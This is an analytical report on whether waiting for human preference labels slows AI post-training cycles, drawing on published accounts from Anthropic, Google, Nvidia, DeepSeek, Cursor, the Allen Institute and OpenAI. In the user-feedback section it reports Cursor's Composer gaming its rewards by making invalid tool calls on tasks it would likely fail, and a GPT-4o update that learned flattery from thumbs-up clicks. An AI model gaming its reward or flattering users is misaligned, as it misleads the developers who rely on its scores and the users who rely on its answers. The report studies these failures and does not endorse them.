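If people had to label the current model's answers at every training step, a team would need something like the online system that Ziegler and colleagues gave up, which paused whenever labelers fell behind. None of the later experiments shows that human labels must be that fresh. Some results favor generating new answers every few steps, but a reward model can score those answers without people.

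A more plausible requirement is that each round include some new human labels. Anthropic's mixture and the simulation by Wolf and colleagues both suggest that older labels can make up part of the total, though neither shows how large a part. That share greatly affects the schedule, so the table applies three possible shares to the invented cycle, in which a full set of labels takes 14 days and everything else takes 28. The table assumes that no other work overlaps with labeling.

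| Human labels the team must renew | Average exposed wait (days) | Average cycle (days) | Speed-up from instant labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, every cycle | 14 | 42 | 1.5 |
| A third of them, every cycle | 4.7 | 32.7 | 1.17 |
| All of them, once every six cycles | 2.3 | 30.3 | 1.08 |

The last row describes a laboratory that collects new labels only when it moves to a new family of models. The evidence best fits the middle row for a laboratory that keeps its objective and prompts the same, though that row's figure of a third is only an illustration. The top row is more likely when the objective changes, or when the model has improved so much that most of the responses being compared are close in quality.

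The wait can be even shorter if people start labeling before training ends. Some of the models Anthropic gave crowdworkers were snapshots from partway through reinforcement learning. A snapshot from a few days before the end of a run should write answers much like the final model's, so a team could have many of its labels by the time the run ends.

Only two of the comparisons here used human labelers, those by Ziegler and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues. Each tested just two ways of collecting labels, on models from 2019 and 2022 respectively, and neither shows how much value a label loses in a week or a month. To find out, a laboratory could train the same model on equal numbers of labels for the outputs of successive earlier versions. A large laboratory that has kept its old labels would need no new training labels, but it would still need people to judge the results.

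## What happened when AI feedback or automatic checks replaced human labels

Since 2022, laboratories have handed part of the judging to other models, automatic checks and the users of their products. If waiting for people to label data had held post-training back, cycles should have become shorter after these changes, so each change is a rough natural experiment. But none of these teams gave up human judgment altogether, so interpreting the results requires knowing which judgments they replaced.

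### Constitutional AI, step by step

Anthropic's 2022 method starts with a helpful model that the company had trained in the usual way on human helpfulness labels. Bai and colleagues gave this model 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them and a model had written the rest. The helpful model often complied, for example by recommending an app when asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi.

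The researchers then told the model to criticize its own answer using a randomly chosen one of 16 written principles, and to rewrite the answer to remove the harm. They did this four times per prompt. The rewritten wifi answer advised against the idea and warned that it might be illegal. They trained a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers, and mixed in the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts to keep it useful. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they rewrote their answers without criticizing them first.

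In the next stage, a separate feedback model replaced the human labelers. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The feedback model received the conversation, one principle and both answers, and chose the answer that fitted the principle better. The researchers trained the preference model on the probability the feedback model gave each answer, such as 70% for the first, instead of just its choice. These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities bunched near 0% and 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%.

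This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons without a person judging any of them. The researchers trained one preference model on these and their human-labeled helpfulness comparisons, then ran reinforcement learning as before.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harmlessness labels. The new models almost never evaded a question, though with too much training they began telling hostile users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The comparison favored the new method because the human labels were collected before Anthropic began discouraging evasive answers. The human-labeled assistant also became steadily less harmful during training, as scored by a model that predicts human ratings of harm on an absolute scale. The experiment is good evidence that AI labels can replace human labels for harmlessness,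 but it doesn't show that they are better than human labels collected for the same objective.

### The human judgments that remained

AI feedback made human harmlessness labels unnecessary, but Anthropic still needed people to supply every helpfulness label and to judge the finished models. Judging the models took about 18,000 comparisons, about 42% of the number of human harmlessness labels Anthropic had collected for training in its earlier project.

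A team choosing its next model would need far fewer comparisons, because these tests covered 24 models. Each comparison involved two models, so each model appeared in about 1,530. Earlier in 2022, Anthropic's crowdworkers had managed 4,400 comparisons a week. At that rate, testing one new model as thoroughly would take about two and a half days.

People can label an earlier model's answers for training while other work continues, but they can't evaluate the finished model until it exists, so the days spent on evaluation are harder to overlap with other work. AI feedback didn't add this wait, because human evaluation had always been part of the cycle. But with AI feedback, a larger share of the remaining wait for people came after training instead of before it.

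Bai and colleagues also proposed having a model label new answers throughout training, which would "fully automate" the weekly updates Anthropic had made with crowdworkers. This would keep the labels from going out of date, but they left the idea for future work. They also warned that developers who need less human feedback may release systems that people have hardly observed. Labelers read many of a model's answers, so a laboratory that stops paying for labels also loses those observations.

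### AI labels against human labels

In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google directly compared human and AI labels, which the Constitutional AI experiment hadn't done. They had a large version of Google's PaLM 2 label pairs of answers that people had already labeled for OpenAI and Anthropic. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model.

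Human raters compared the two trained models' answers with each other and with those of a baseline that had only supervised fine-tuning. Both trained models wrote longer answers than the baseline. Raters tend to like longer answers, so the researchers also estimated which answers they would have chosen if the lengths had been equal.

| Model that raters preferred | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
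|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-label model over baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI-label model over baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| AI-label model over human-label model | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Length explains much of the gain on summaries, but AI and human labels still performed about equally well after accounting for length. AI labels did better on harmlessness. Raters judged 88% of the answers from the model trained on AI labels to be harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline.

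Reward models trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human labels. On helpful dialogue, they got 67.8% of held-out human choices right, compared with 76.0%. Yet the assistants trained with the two kinds of reward model were equally good, so a reward model's accuracy only loosely predicts how useful it is.

Lee and colleagues also tried skipping the labels and the reward model by having a language model score each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those from the ordinary AI-label method 60% of the time when both methods used a labeler of the same size. This version has no labeling stage and always scores the current model's answers.

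The study can't show whether fresh human labels would have done better than AI feedback. All the labeled answers came from other companies' older models, so the human labels were already stale. Nobody had to wait for those labels, so the study couldn't measure any delay from human labeling. Lee and colleagues still collected about 18,000 human ratings to judge the results.

### Fewer human labels, but seldom none

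Later work used even fewer human labels. *ALMA* (2024) reports training the pretrained Llama 3 model for 11 rounds, starting with fewer than 10,000 human-labeled examples, under 1% of the usual amount. The resulting model came close to Meta's post-trained version on five benchmarks. However, models scored those benchmarks, and a model trained on other models' preferences may do better with such judges than with people.

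Lambert reports that, as of 2026, academic studies find synthetic preference data works about as well as human data, but leading laboratories keep buying human data. He puts the price of a human preference at $1 to more than $10 and that of an AI preference at under a cent, so the laboratories must think human data is worth the extra money. He notes that nobody has studied whether human labels give finer control over a product's behavior.

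Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. If some labelers click the wrong answer at random, their errors roughly cancel out with enough labels. But if a model judge consistently favors confident answers, a million more of its labels will repeat the same mistake, and reinforcement learning will make the assistant more confident. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) analyzes a way to address this by combining a small set of human labels with a much larger set of AI labels. Lambert describes other work that sends the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

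A mixture of this kind saves less time than the drop in human labels suggests. Suppose a vendor needs a week to start and then delivers 10,000 labels a week. An order of 20,000 takes three weeks, and an order of 2,000 takes 1.2 weeks. Cutting the human labels by 90% cuts the labeling time by only 60%, because the vendor still needs a week to start. To avoid that delay, the team would have to order no human labels, or order them early enough that they never hold up training.

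### Nvidia's mostly synthetic assistant

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how Nvidia post-trained a large general assistant with only about 20,000 human-annotated examples. Half were used for supervised fine-tuning and half for the reward model and preference training. Nvidia's pipeline generated over 98% of the training data for these stages.

Nvidia had several intermediate models write answers to each prompt. If a math problem had a known solution, or a program could test whether an answer followed its instructions, Nvidia used that check to choose the better answer. For everything else, it first used a language model as the judge, asking it twice with the order of the answers swapped and keeping only consistent verdicts. It later switched to a reward model trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples. On a benchmark's hardest chat comparisons, the reward model was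 right 87% of the time and the language model 54%, so a modest number of human labels greatly improved the automatic judging. The reward model then ranked most of the 300,000 pairs in the final preference dataset, which Nvidia used for three rounds of training.

Nvidia also did this work in parallel with pretraining. It used an existing open model, Mixtral, to generate the first training data, then post-trained an unfinished checkpoint of Nemotron on that data. The resulting model was better than Mixtral, so Nvidia used it to generate the data for the next checkpoint. Nvidia had presumably done much of the experimenting by the time pretraining ended. But a laboratory could also collect human labels during pretraining, so any time saved comes partly from scheduling.

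Sources disagree on whether quality held up. In Nvidia's own test, trained annotators compared Nemotron with a version of GPT-4 on 136 prompts. Nemotron won 28%, lost 25% and tied the rest. But Lambert wrote in Interconnects in 2024 that Nemotron was "largely not seen as a comparably strong fine-tune" to Llama 3.1. He thought Meta had probably spent at least $10 million to $20 million on human preferences for Llama 3.1. Lambert was describing Nemotron's reputation, and the two models also differed in their pretraining.

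If Lambert is right, the loss in quality has to be weighed against the time saved, but nobody has measured how much improvement per cycle Nvidia gave up, if any.

### Rewards that need no preference labels

For some tasks a program can check the answer, so nobody has to judge which of two answers is better. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, starting directly from a pretrained model. A program compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and ran solutions to competitive programming problems on test cases. The model earned one reward for passing these checks and another, equally weighted, for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places.

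The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A_i is about +1.73 for each correct answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek therefore needed hard questions that the model could sometimes answer correctly, and writing those also takes work.

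Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition for American high school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training used about 5.3 million graded answers. The model wrote 8,192 answers at a time and trained on each batch before writing the next, about 650 times in all. If people had needed a day to grade each batch, grading would have taken 21 months. No laboratory would have tried that, so automatic checks made a new kind of training possible here, and it makes little sense to compare its length with that of an older cycle.

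R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make the public model, R1, DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning and a final stage of reinforcement learning with preference rewards for general requests. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, provided the helpfulness preferences by judging each pair of answers four times. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Scores at different points in training show what each kind of reward improved. The last two tests use a model to judge chat answers.

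| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the final stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 mathematics, % correct | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces programming, percentile | 80.4 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Training only on checked answers produced a model that was strong at mathematics but poor at conversation. The final training stage hardly changed the mathematics score but raised the chat scores a lot. Some of that rise may come from the model learning to write answers that model judges rate highly, since DeepSeek-V3 had labeled the preference pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format.

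DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit the reward model's errors. A model supplied the labels behind the helpfulness rewards, so DeepSeek wasn't waiting for people to label data. This is some of the best evidence that getting preference labels quickly doesn't remove the limit on preference training, though it comes from one laboratory and one recipe.

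Guo and colleagues couldn't build a dependable automatic check for writing. For tasks without a reliable signal, they used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Software engineering tasks could be checked automatically, but evaluations took so long that DeepSeek did little large-scale training on them, and R1 was only slightly better at them than DeepSeek-V3.

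*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with rubrics, which are written criteria for a good answer. One of Lambert's examples is a rubric for a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. It includes a strict rule that there be exactly five and a looser principle that the language be engaging. In DeepSeek's version, the model being trained also does the grading, and reinforcement learning improves its answering and grading together.

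DeepSeek reports better performance from this method with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". But Lambert notes that models tend to prefer their own answers, which is a concern when a model grades itself. Even a small set of human annotations could cause a delay if it has to be renewed for each model.

### Users as labelers

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, gets its human feedback from customers at work. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified version, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward is

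$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of success. The editor handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each training cycle takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests for regressions, and releases the new checkpoint if the results are good. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in users'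 code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

So one cycle of collecting human reactions, training, evaluation and release can fit into five hours. The reactions come from people who are already using the product, so nobody has to schedule them. Coding also suits this approach because it gives quick and fairly clear signals. Users usually react to an edit within an hour, though Jackson and colleagues expect that to stretch to several hours as the model takes on longer tasks.

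User signals also have gaps that a model can exploit. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool such as a file reader, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor found both problems and changed the rewards. OpenAI's 2025 problem with thumbs-up clicks rewarding flattery was harder to catch, perhaps because flattery, unlike a broken edit, pleases users.

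One response is to train only on labels from attentive users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing people answers from two different models and tracking each person's choices to estimate how carefully they judge. Labels would still come from ordinary use, but some would be discarded.

### Did the time between versions fall?

To answer this directly, we would need to know how long one team's cycle took before and after it replaced human labels, for similar changes to similar models. We found no such pair of figures in the accounts from Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, DeepSeek or Cursor. Cursor gives the length of its new loop, but no earlier figure for comparison.

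Most other companies release a named model every few months, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. Cursor's two hours cover one small update, while a named release may contain thousands, so the more than thousandfold difference between the two intervals doesn't measure a speed-up. Cursor also makes named releases. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a version trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, with automatic tests supplying rewards for some of them. The five-hour loop adjusts a model between such releases and hasn't replaced them.

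Even the fast user-feedback loop is slow compared with automatic checking. At five hours per batch, R1-Zero's 650 batches would take about four and a half months. User feedback is faster than contract labeling, but it suits small corrections better than long training runs.

Public release dates don't help much either. If a laboratory puts four of the invented 42-day cycles into each release, its versions come out 168 days apart. Instant labels would shorten that to 112 days. If the gap fell to 84 days, an outsider might credit the new labels with the whole drop, but the laboratory would also reach 84 days by keeping its slow human labels and releasing after two cycles instead of four. Real laboratories were also buying more compute, hiring more people and changing their training methods over these years, and any of these could have changed the release dates.

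A comparison within one laboratory would avoid some of these problems. Automatic checks reduced the need for labels much more in mathematics than in writing, so if waiting for labels had limited progress, mathematics should have improved faster than writing after the change. It did at DeepSeek, but checked rewards are also harder to exploit than preference rewards, which let the company train on them for thousands of steps instead of hundreds. Better rewards would have helped mathematics even if they had arrived no sooner than human labels.

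A laboratory could separate the effect of feedback speed from that of feedback quality by training twice with the same automatic rewards, using them immediately in one run and delaying each batch in the other by the time human labeling would have taken. The difference in total time would depend on how much other useful work the team did during the delays, which the published accounts leave out.

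## Where the time goes when labels are quick

DeepSeek used no human judgments to reward R1-Zero, but the training run still took more than eight days. *DeepSeek-R1* reports about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, or about 18 minutes for each of roughly 650 batches. DeepSeek could run that many batches because each one was quick.

Training Llama 2-Chat took less time than collecting labels for it. Meta collected an average of 2.8 weekly batches of labels for each version, while the final stage of reinforcement learning took 18 to 37 hours. When a team doesn't have to wait for labelers, the length of its cycle depends on training, testing, engineering and approval. Developers have published durations for only some of this work.

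### Training runs as long as label rounds

MiniMax trained its M1 reasoning model with reinforcement learning for three weeks on 512 GPUs, according to *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Automatic checks graded the model's answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems. For question answering and creative writing, MiniMax used language models as reward models, so it didn't have to wait for labelers on these tasks either during the run.

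*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning took about five days for Olmo 3 Think 32B, the Allen Institute for AI's largest reasoning model at the time. After releasing it, the team continued their best run for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1. The total of about 26 days is close to the 28 that Lambert gives for the full run.

Training an agent to use software can also take days. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes training models to operate a computer, with rewards from automatic checks. A run of 1,000 steps took about five days, both for a 35-billion-parameter model on 192 GPUs and for a 397-billion-parameter model on 512. *Glasseek* (2026) reports training a 9-billion-parameter search agent in about two days on 32 GPUs.

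| Reinforcement learning run | Length (days) | GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (DeepSeek) | 8.3 | 512 | 101,000 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 3.3 | 512 | 41,000 |
| M1 (MiniMax) | 21 | 512 | 258,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 5 | Not given | Not given |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, continuation | 21 | 224 | 113,000 |
| Computer-use agent, larger model | 5 | 512 | 61,000 |
| Search agent | 2 | 32 | 1,500 |

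These lengths depend on how many GPUs a team uses and when it decides to stop. Olmo 3 was good enough to release after five days, so the other 21 days were optional. A model also improves during a useful training run, but not while its developers wait for labels. A three-week run is therefore not evidence of a three-week delay. It looks more like the behavior Gustafson described, in which people with a faster machine take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner.

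### Waiting for the model to finish writing

*MiniMax-M1* describes the computation and delay of generating a model's responses as "often the primary bottlenecks" in reinforcement learning. Reasoning models make this worse because they may write tens of thousands of tokens before giving an answer. MiniMax designed M1 to write 100,000 tokens with about a quarter of the computation that DeepSeek's R1 needs.

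*INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on another reasoning model, explains why long answers waste computing time. In a traditional system, training on a batch can't begin until the slowest answer is complete. If most answers take ten minutes and one takes thirty, much of the hardware has little to do for the last twenty minutes. The INTELLECT-3 system instead starts a new answer whenever one finishes. It also loads each update to the model as soon as it is ready, even if some answers are unfinished. This is faster, but one answer can contain text from two or more versions of the model, which makes it slightly less on-policy.

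Olmo's training software spent about 75% of its time waiting for answers, even after much engineering. Ettinger and colleagues say improvements to their methods and infrastructure made reinforcement learning four times as fast. At the old speed, the 21-day continuation would have taken 84 days. The 63 days saved are more than four times what instant labels would save in the invented 42-day cycle. In practice, the team would probably have stopped sooner at the old speed and released a weaker model.

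The computer-use agents needed even more equipment, because each attempt at a task ran on its own virtual machine. The developers ran 2,000 of these machines in parallel, but the training GPUs were still comparatively idle while the attempts finished. The search agent made only 128 attempts per training step, and each step averaged about 29 minutes.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues' training program paused whenever labelers fell behind. In these newer systems, the training software waits for the model instead. A lab can shorten this wait with better software or more GPUs.

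### Nine days of post-training

Ettinger and colleagues also report their post-training schedule, which is rare. Pretraining Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine more.

Supervised fine-tuning took about two of the nine days. The team tried four learning rates in parallel, on 256 GPUs each, for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating the results, merging models and confirming which one to keep. Direct preference optimization came next, and trying a full set of learning rates took about 18 hours, but cluster faults stretched the work over several days. The final five days went to reinforcement learning, which lost at least a day to further faults.

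If fine-tuning took two of the team's nine days and reinforcement learning took five, about two were left for preference optimization, which needed less than one day of training. Unstable hardware and software may therefore have delayed the team by around two days, several times as long as the 12 hours of evaluation after fine-tuning.

Two weeks of human labeling, with no other work under way, would still have stretched this schedule from nine days to 23, with labeling taking 61% of the total. Including the 21 extra days for Olmo 3.1, labeling would have taken 14 of 44 days, or 32%. Slow labeling could easily be the longest step for a team that already has a working recipe and wants to apply it quickly.

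But the nine days don't include most of the research. The team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the large one. Ettinger and colleagues warn that major changes or new research ideas could make the timeline much longer. They had to repeat each stage with different settings because researchers can't yet predict which settings will suit a given model.

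DeepSeek also experimented on a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, before training R1-Zero. At MiniMax, M1's rewards at first did not rise during training. The researchers traced the problem to a difference in numerical precision between the software that generated the answers and the software that trained the model. They also found that a standard training algorithm was discarding rare words that often mark a turn in the model's reasoning, such as "However" and "Wait", so they designed a new algorithm. Neither company reports how long this work took. It may have taken longer than the final runs, and faster labels would not have sped up the search for a precision error.

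### Tests that cost more without taking much longer

Testing has become expensive enough that some people now call it the bottleneck. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an analysis published on Hugging Face, collects the costs of more than a dozen tests. Testing nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000. Running every test eight times to measure reliability would raise the cost to about $320,000.

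Repeated runs matter because agents are inconsistent. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's score can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% if it has to succeed on all eight runs. A lab that tests each new model once could easily accept a change that did nothing or reject one that helped.

Testers have few ways to cut these costs. For older benchmarks with fixed questions, researchers found they could use 100 to 200 times less computation and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best general method reduces the work only by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

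Most of this concerns money, however, and high costs don't necessarily lengthen a cycle. Evaluation looks like a "rounding error" beside the $50 million to $100 million cost of training a leading model, according to the analysis. The laboratories that train those models can afford the tests much more easily than the academic groups and journalists who want to check the results.

A laboratory with enough money can also run many tests at once. MLE-Bench, for example, gives an agent 24 hours and one GPU for each of 75 machine learning competitions, or 1,800 GPU-hours in all. This would take 75 days on a single GPU, but it takes one day on 75 GPUs. The test can't be much shorter, because each attempt may use its full 24 hours. PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce research papers, similarly allows 12 hours for each paper. With these tests, each round of evaluation takes at least about a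 day, compared with a week or more for a typical batch of human labels in 2023.

The floor matters more when a team tests often. If a team ran a 24-hour test after fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, and waited for each result before continuing, it would add three days to a schedule like Olmo's, making it a third longer. It could save most of that time by starting the next stage with the most promising candidate while the test ran, and going back if the results were bad.

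Tests by outside specialists are harder to speed up with money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some testers had only days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Many shared a single connection with other testers and soon reached its usage limit, so they couldn't run large evaluations in the time available.

The calendar for such a release would show only a few days of outside testing. But a laboratory can shorten testing by skipping work as well as by working faster, so the time a stage takes is a poor measure of the time it needs when the release date takes priority. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that waiting until release to test is too late because a dangerous model could already do harm during training or internal tests. Testing during training would also let the two stages overlap,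 though developers would still have to test the finished model for anything that changed after the earlier tests.

### Quick feedback and a withdrawn model

OpenAI used user clicks to train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, and it could gather those clicks without waiting for labelers. The failure came later, when the company released the model without a launch test for sycophancy and despite some expert testers' doubts.

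The whole cycle therefore produced a model that OpenAI couldn't keep. If one in four of the invented 42-day cycles ends in a withdrawal, a laboratory spends an average of 56 days on each model it keeps. The extra 14 days equal the labeling time in that example. OpenAI hasn't published how often its updates fail at this stage, and one in four is probably far too high for public releases. But teams also spend time on the many candidates they reject before release.

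Slower feedback from paid labelers might have helped, but only if someone had thought to tell them to mark flattering answers down. The expert testers did notice a problem in time, but acting on their doubts would have meant delaying the launch to find out what was wrong. The company already had some of the information it needed but lacked a good way to weigh it.

### The work that agents finish least often

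People also have to choose the experiments, write the code and decide what the results mean. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks of this kind. The name refers to a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations down into tasks. Epoch AI sorts its own list into six groups:

- deciding what to work on;
- designing ideas and specifications;
- building code and datasets;
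- running training, tests and services;
- analyzing results;
- communicating them.

None of the groups is devoted to labeling, which would fall under building datasets, in the same group as all the work of writing code. Labeling is a small part of the list, but the number of tasks doesn't show how long each one takes. If it were one entry out of sixty, labeling would be less than 2% of the list, yet it takes a third of the time in the invented cycle. Epoch AI also split tasks whenever it thought AI would automate their parts at very different times, so the count depends partly on what is difficult for AI. The list describes work, so it has no natural place for the weeks a team spends waiting for a vendor.

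The list is more useful for seeing what work would remain if labels were instant. OpenAI used it to classify how its researchers use coding agents, models that write and run code on their own. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents were doing more of every kind of research work than in January, though high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output. By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

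OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become "the important bottlenecks to future progress". This reasoning, which is the same as in Amdahl's law, may help explain why human labels attracted so much attention in 2022, when reward models already scored answers automatically but people still had to supply the comparisons.

A follow-up in November estimated how often agents complete different kinds of tasks without human help. They completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models and serves them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

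Suppose a researcher spends ten hours on monitoring and ten on writing serving code, and every success by an agent saves all the human time on that task. Monitoring would then take 2.1 hours and serving code 7.5. The researcher would finish about twice as fast, but serving code would grow from half of their time to 78%. The real saving would be smaller, because people have to check the agents' work and recover from their failures. In the September figures, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

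This weakness matters for post-training because reinforcement learning depends heavily on the software that runs models. Much of the speed-up in systems like INTELLECT-3's came from generating answers more efficiently. If agents struggle with that kind of code, engineers who can improve it may stay scarce longer than people who can monitor a training run. This is an inference from figures for two broad categories, which OpenAI doesn't break down by stage of training.

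Agents are improving quickly. Their success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. EconoTimes notes that researchers may have changed what they gave agents to do, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone.

Some waits inside OpenAI also seem to have shortened. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing capacity had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be due to agents.

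Compute may be the next limit. OpenAI writes that compute could become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. This implies that they valued a given share of compute more than the same share of staff.

### Waiting for approval

Sometimes a company pauses training even though it has the model, rewards and computers it needs. In the summer of 2026, a security incident led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Some research continued, but the compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions.

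OpenAI imposed a second restriction on August 7, after preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of these GPUs, and that the total allocation fell by only about 2%.

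So a blocked step doesn't have to leave resources idle. The first restriction disrupted the shared system that researchers used for training, so they had fewer ways to work around it. The second applied to only one class of model, so researchers could quickly use the GPUs for other models. A laboratory waiting for human labels is usually in the second situation, because it can still train other models when the labels for one are late.

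But a blocked model can still fall behind schedule while the GPUs are busy with other models. That other work shortened Astra's cycle only if Astra's developers needed the results. Otherwise, Astra was delayed as much as if the GPUs had been switched off. So whether waiting for labels slowed a company down depends on whether we measure the progress of one model or of the whole laboratory.

The two-week pause was as long as the labeling stage in the invented cycle, but labeling happens in every cycle. If a pause like OpenAI's occurred once a year, it would take 14 days, while labeling would take about 120 days across the year's 8.7 cycles. Pauses would have to be longer or much more common to take as much time as an unavoidable wait for labels in every cycle.

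Anthropic announced a longer delay in November 2026. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is as long as the whole invented cycle, but it applies to pretraining. Smaller-scale research continues, and post-training of existing models could go on too, but post-training of the new model will have to start later.

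Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Unlike a wait for labels, these delays are partly meant to give people time to find problems before the model is in wider use. Faster feedback might help the company improve its filters sooner, but it couldn't shorten the fixed 14-day wait.

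### People who make the tasks

Automatic rewards also moved some human work earlier. Before a program can grade an answer, someone has to supply a problem, a way to check answers and, for agents, a realistic environment to work in. MiniMax built sandboxes where M1 could work on real software problems and test its changes. Models now do much of this preparation, but companies also pay experts to write difficult tasks and build training environments.

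This work can also cause delays, because a laboratory may have to find a specialist, explain what it wants, and fix errors that would reward the wrong behavior. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, based on serious unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his team would have had to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

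Canal's example is a test, but a company would face the same problem if it wanted such tasks for training. It could order them months ahead and reuse them, as with other training tasks. It would have to wait only when its models learned to solve the old tasks faster than people and other models could produce new ones.
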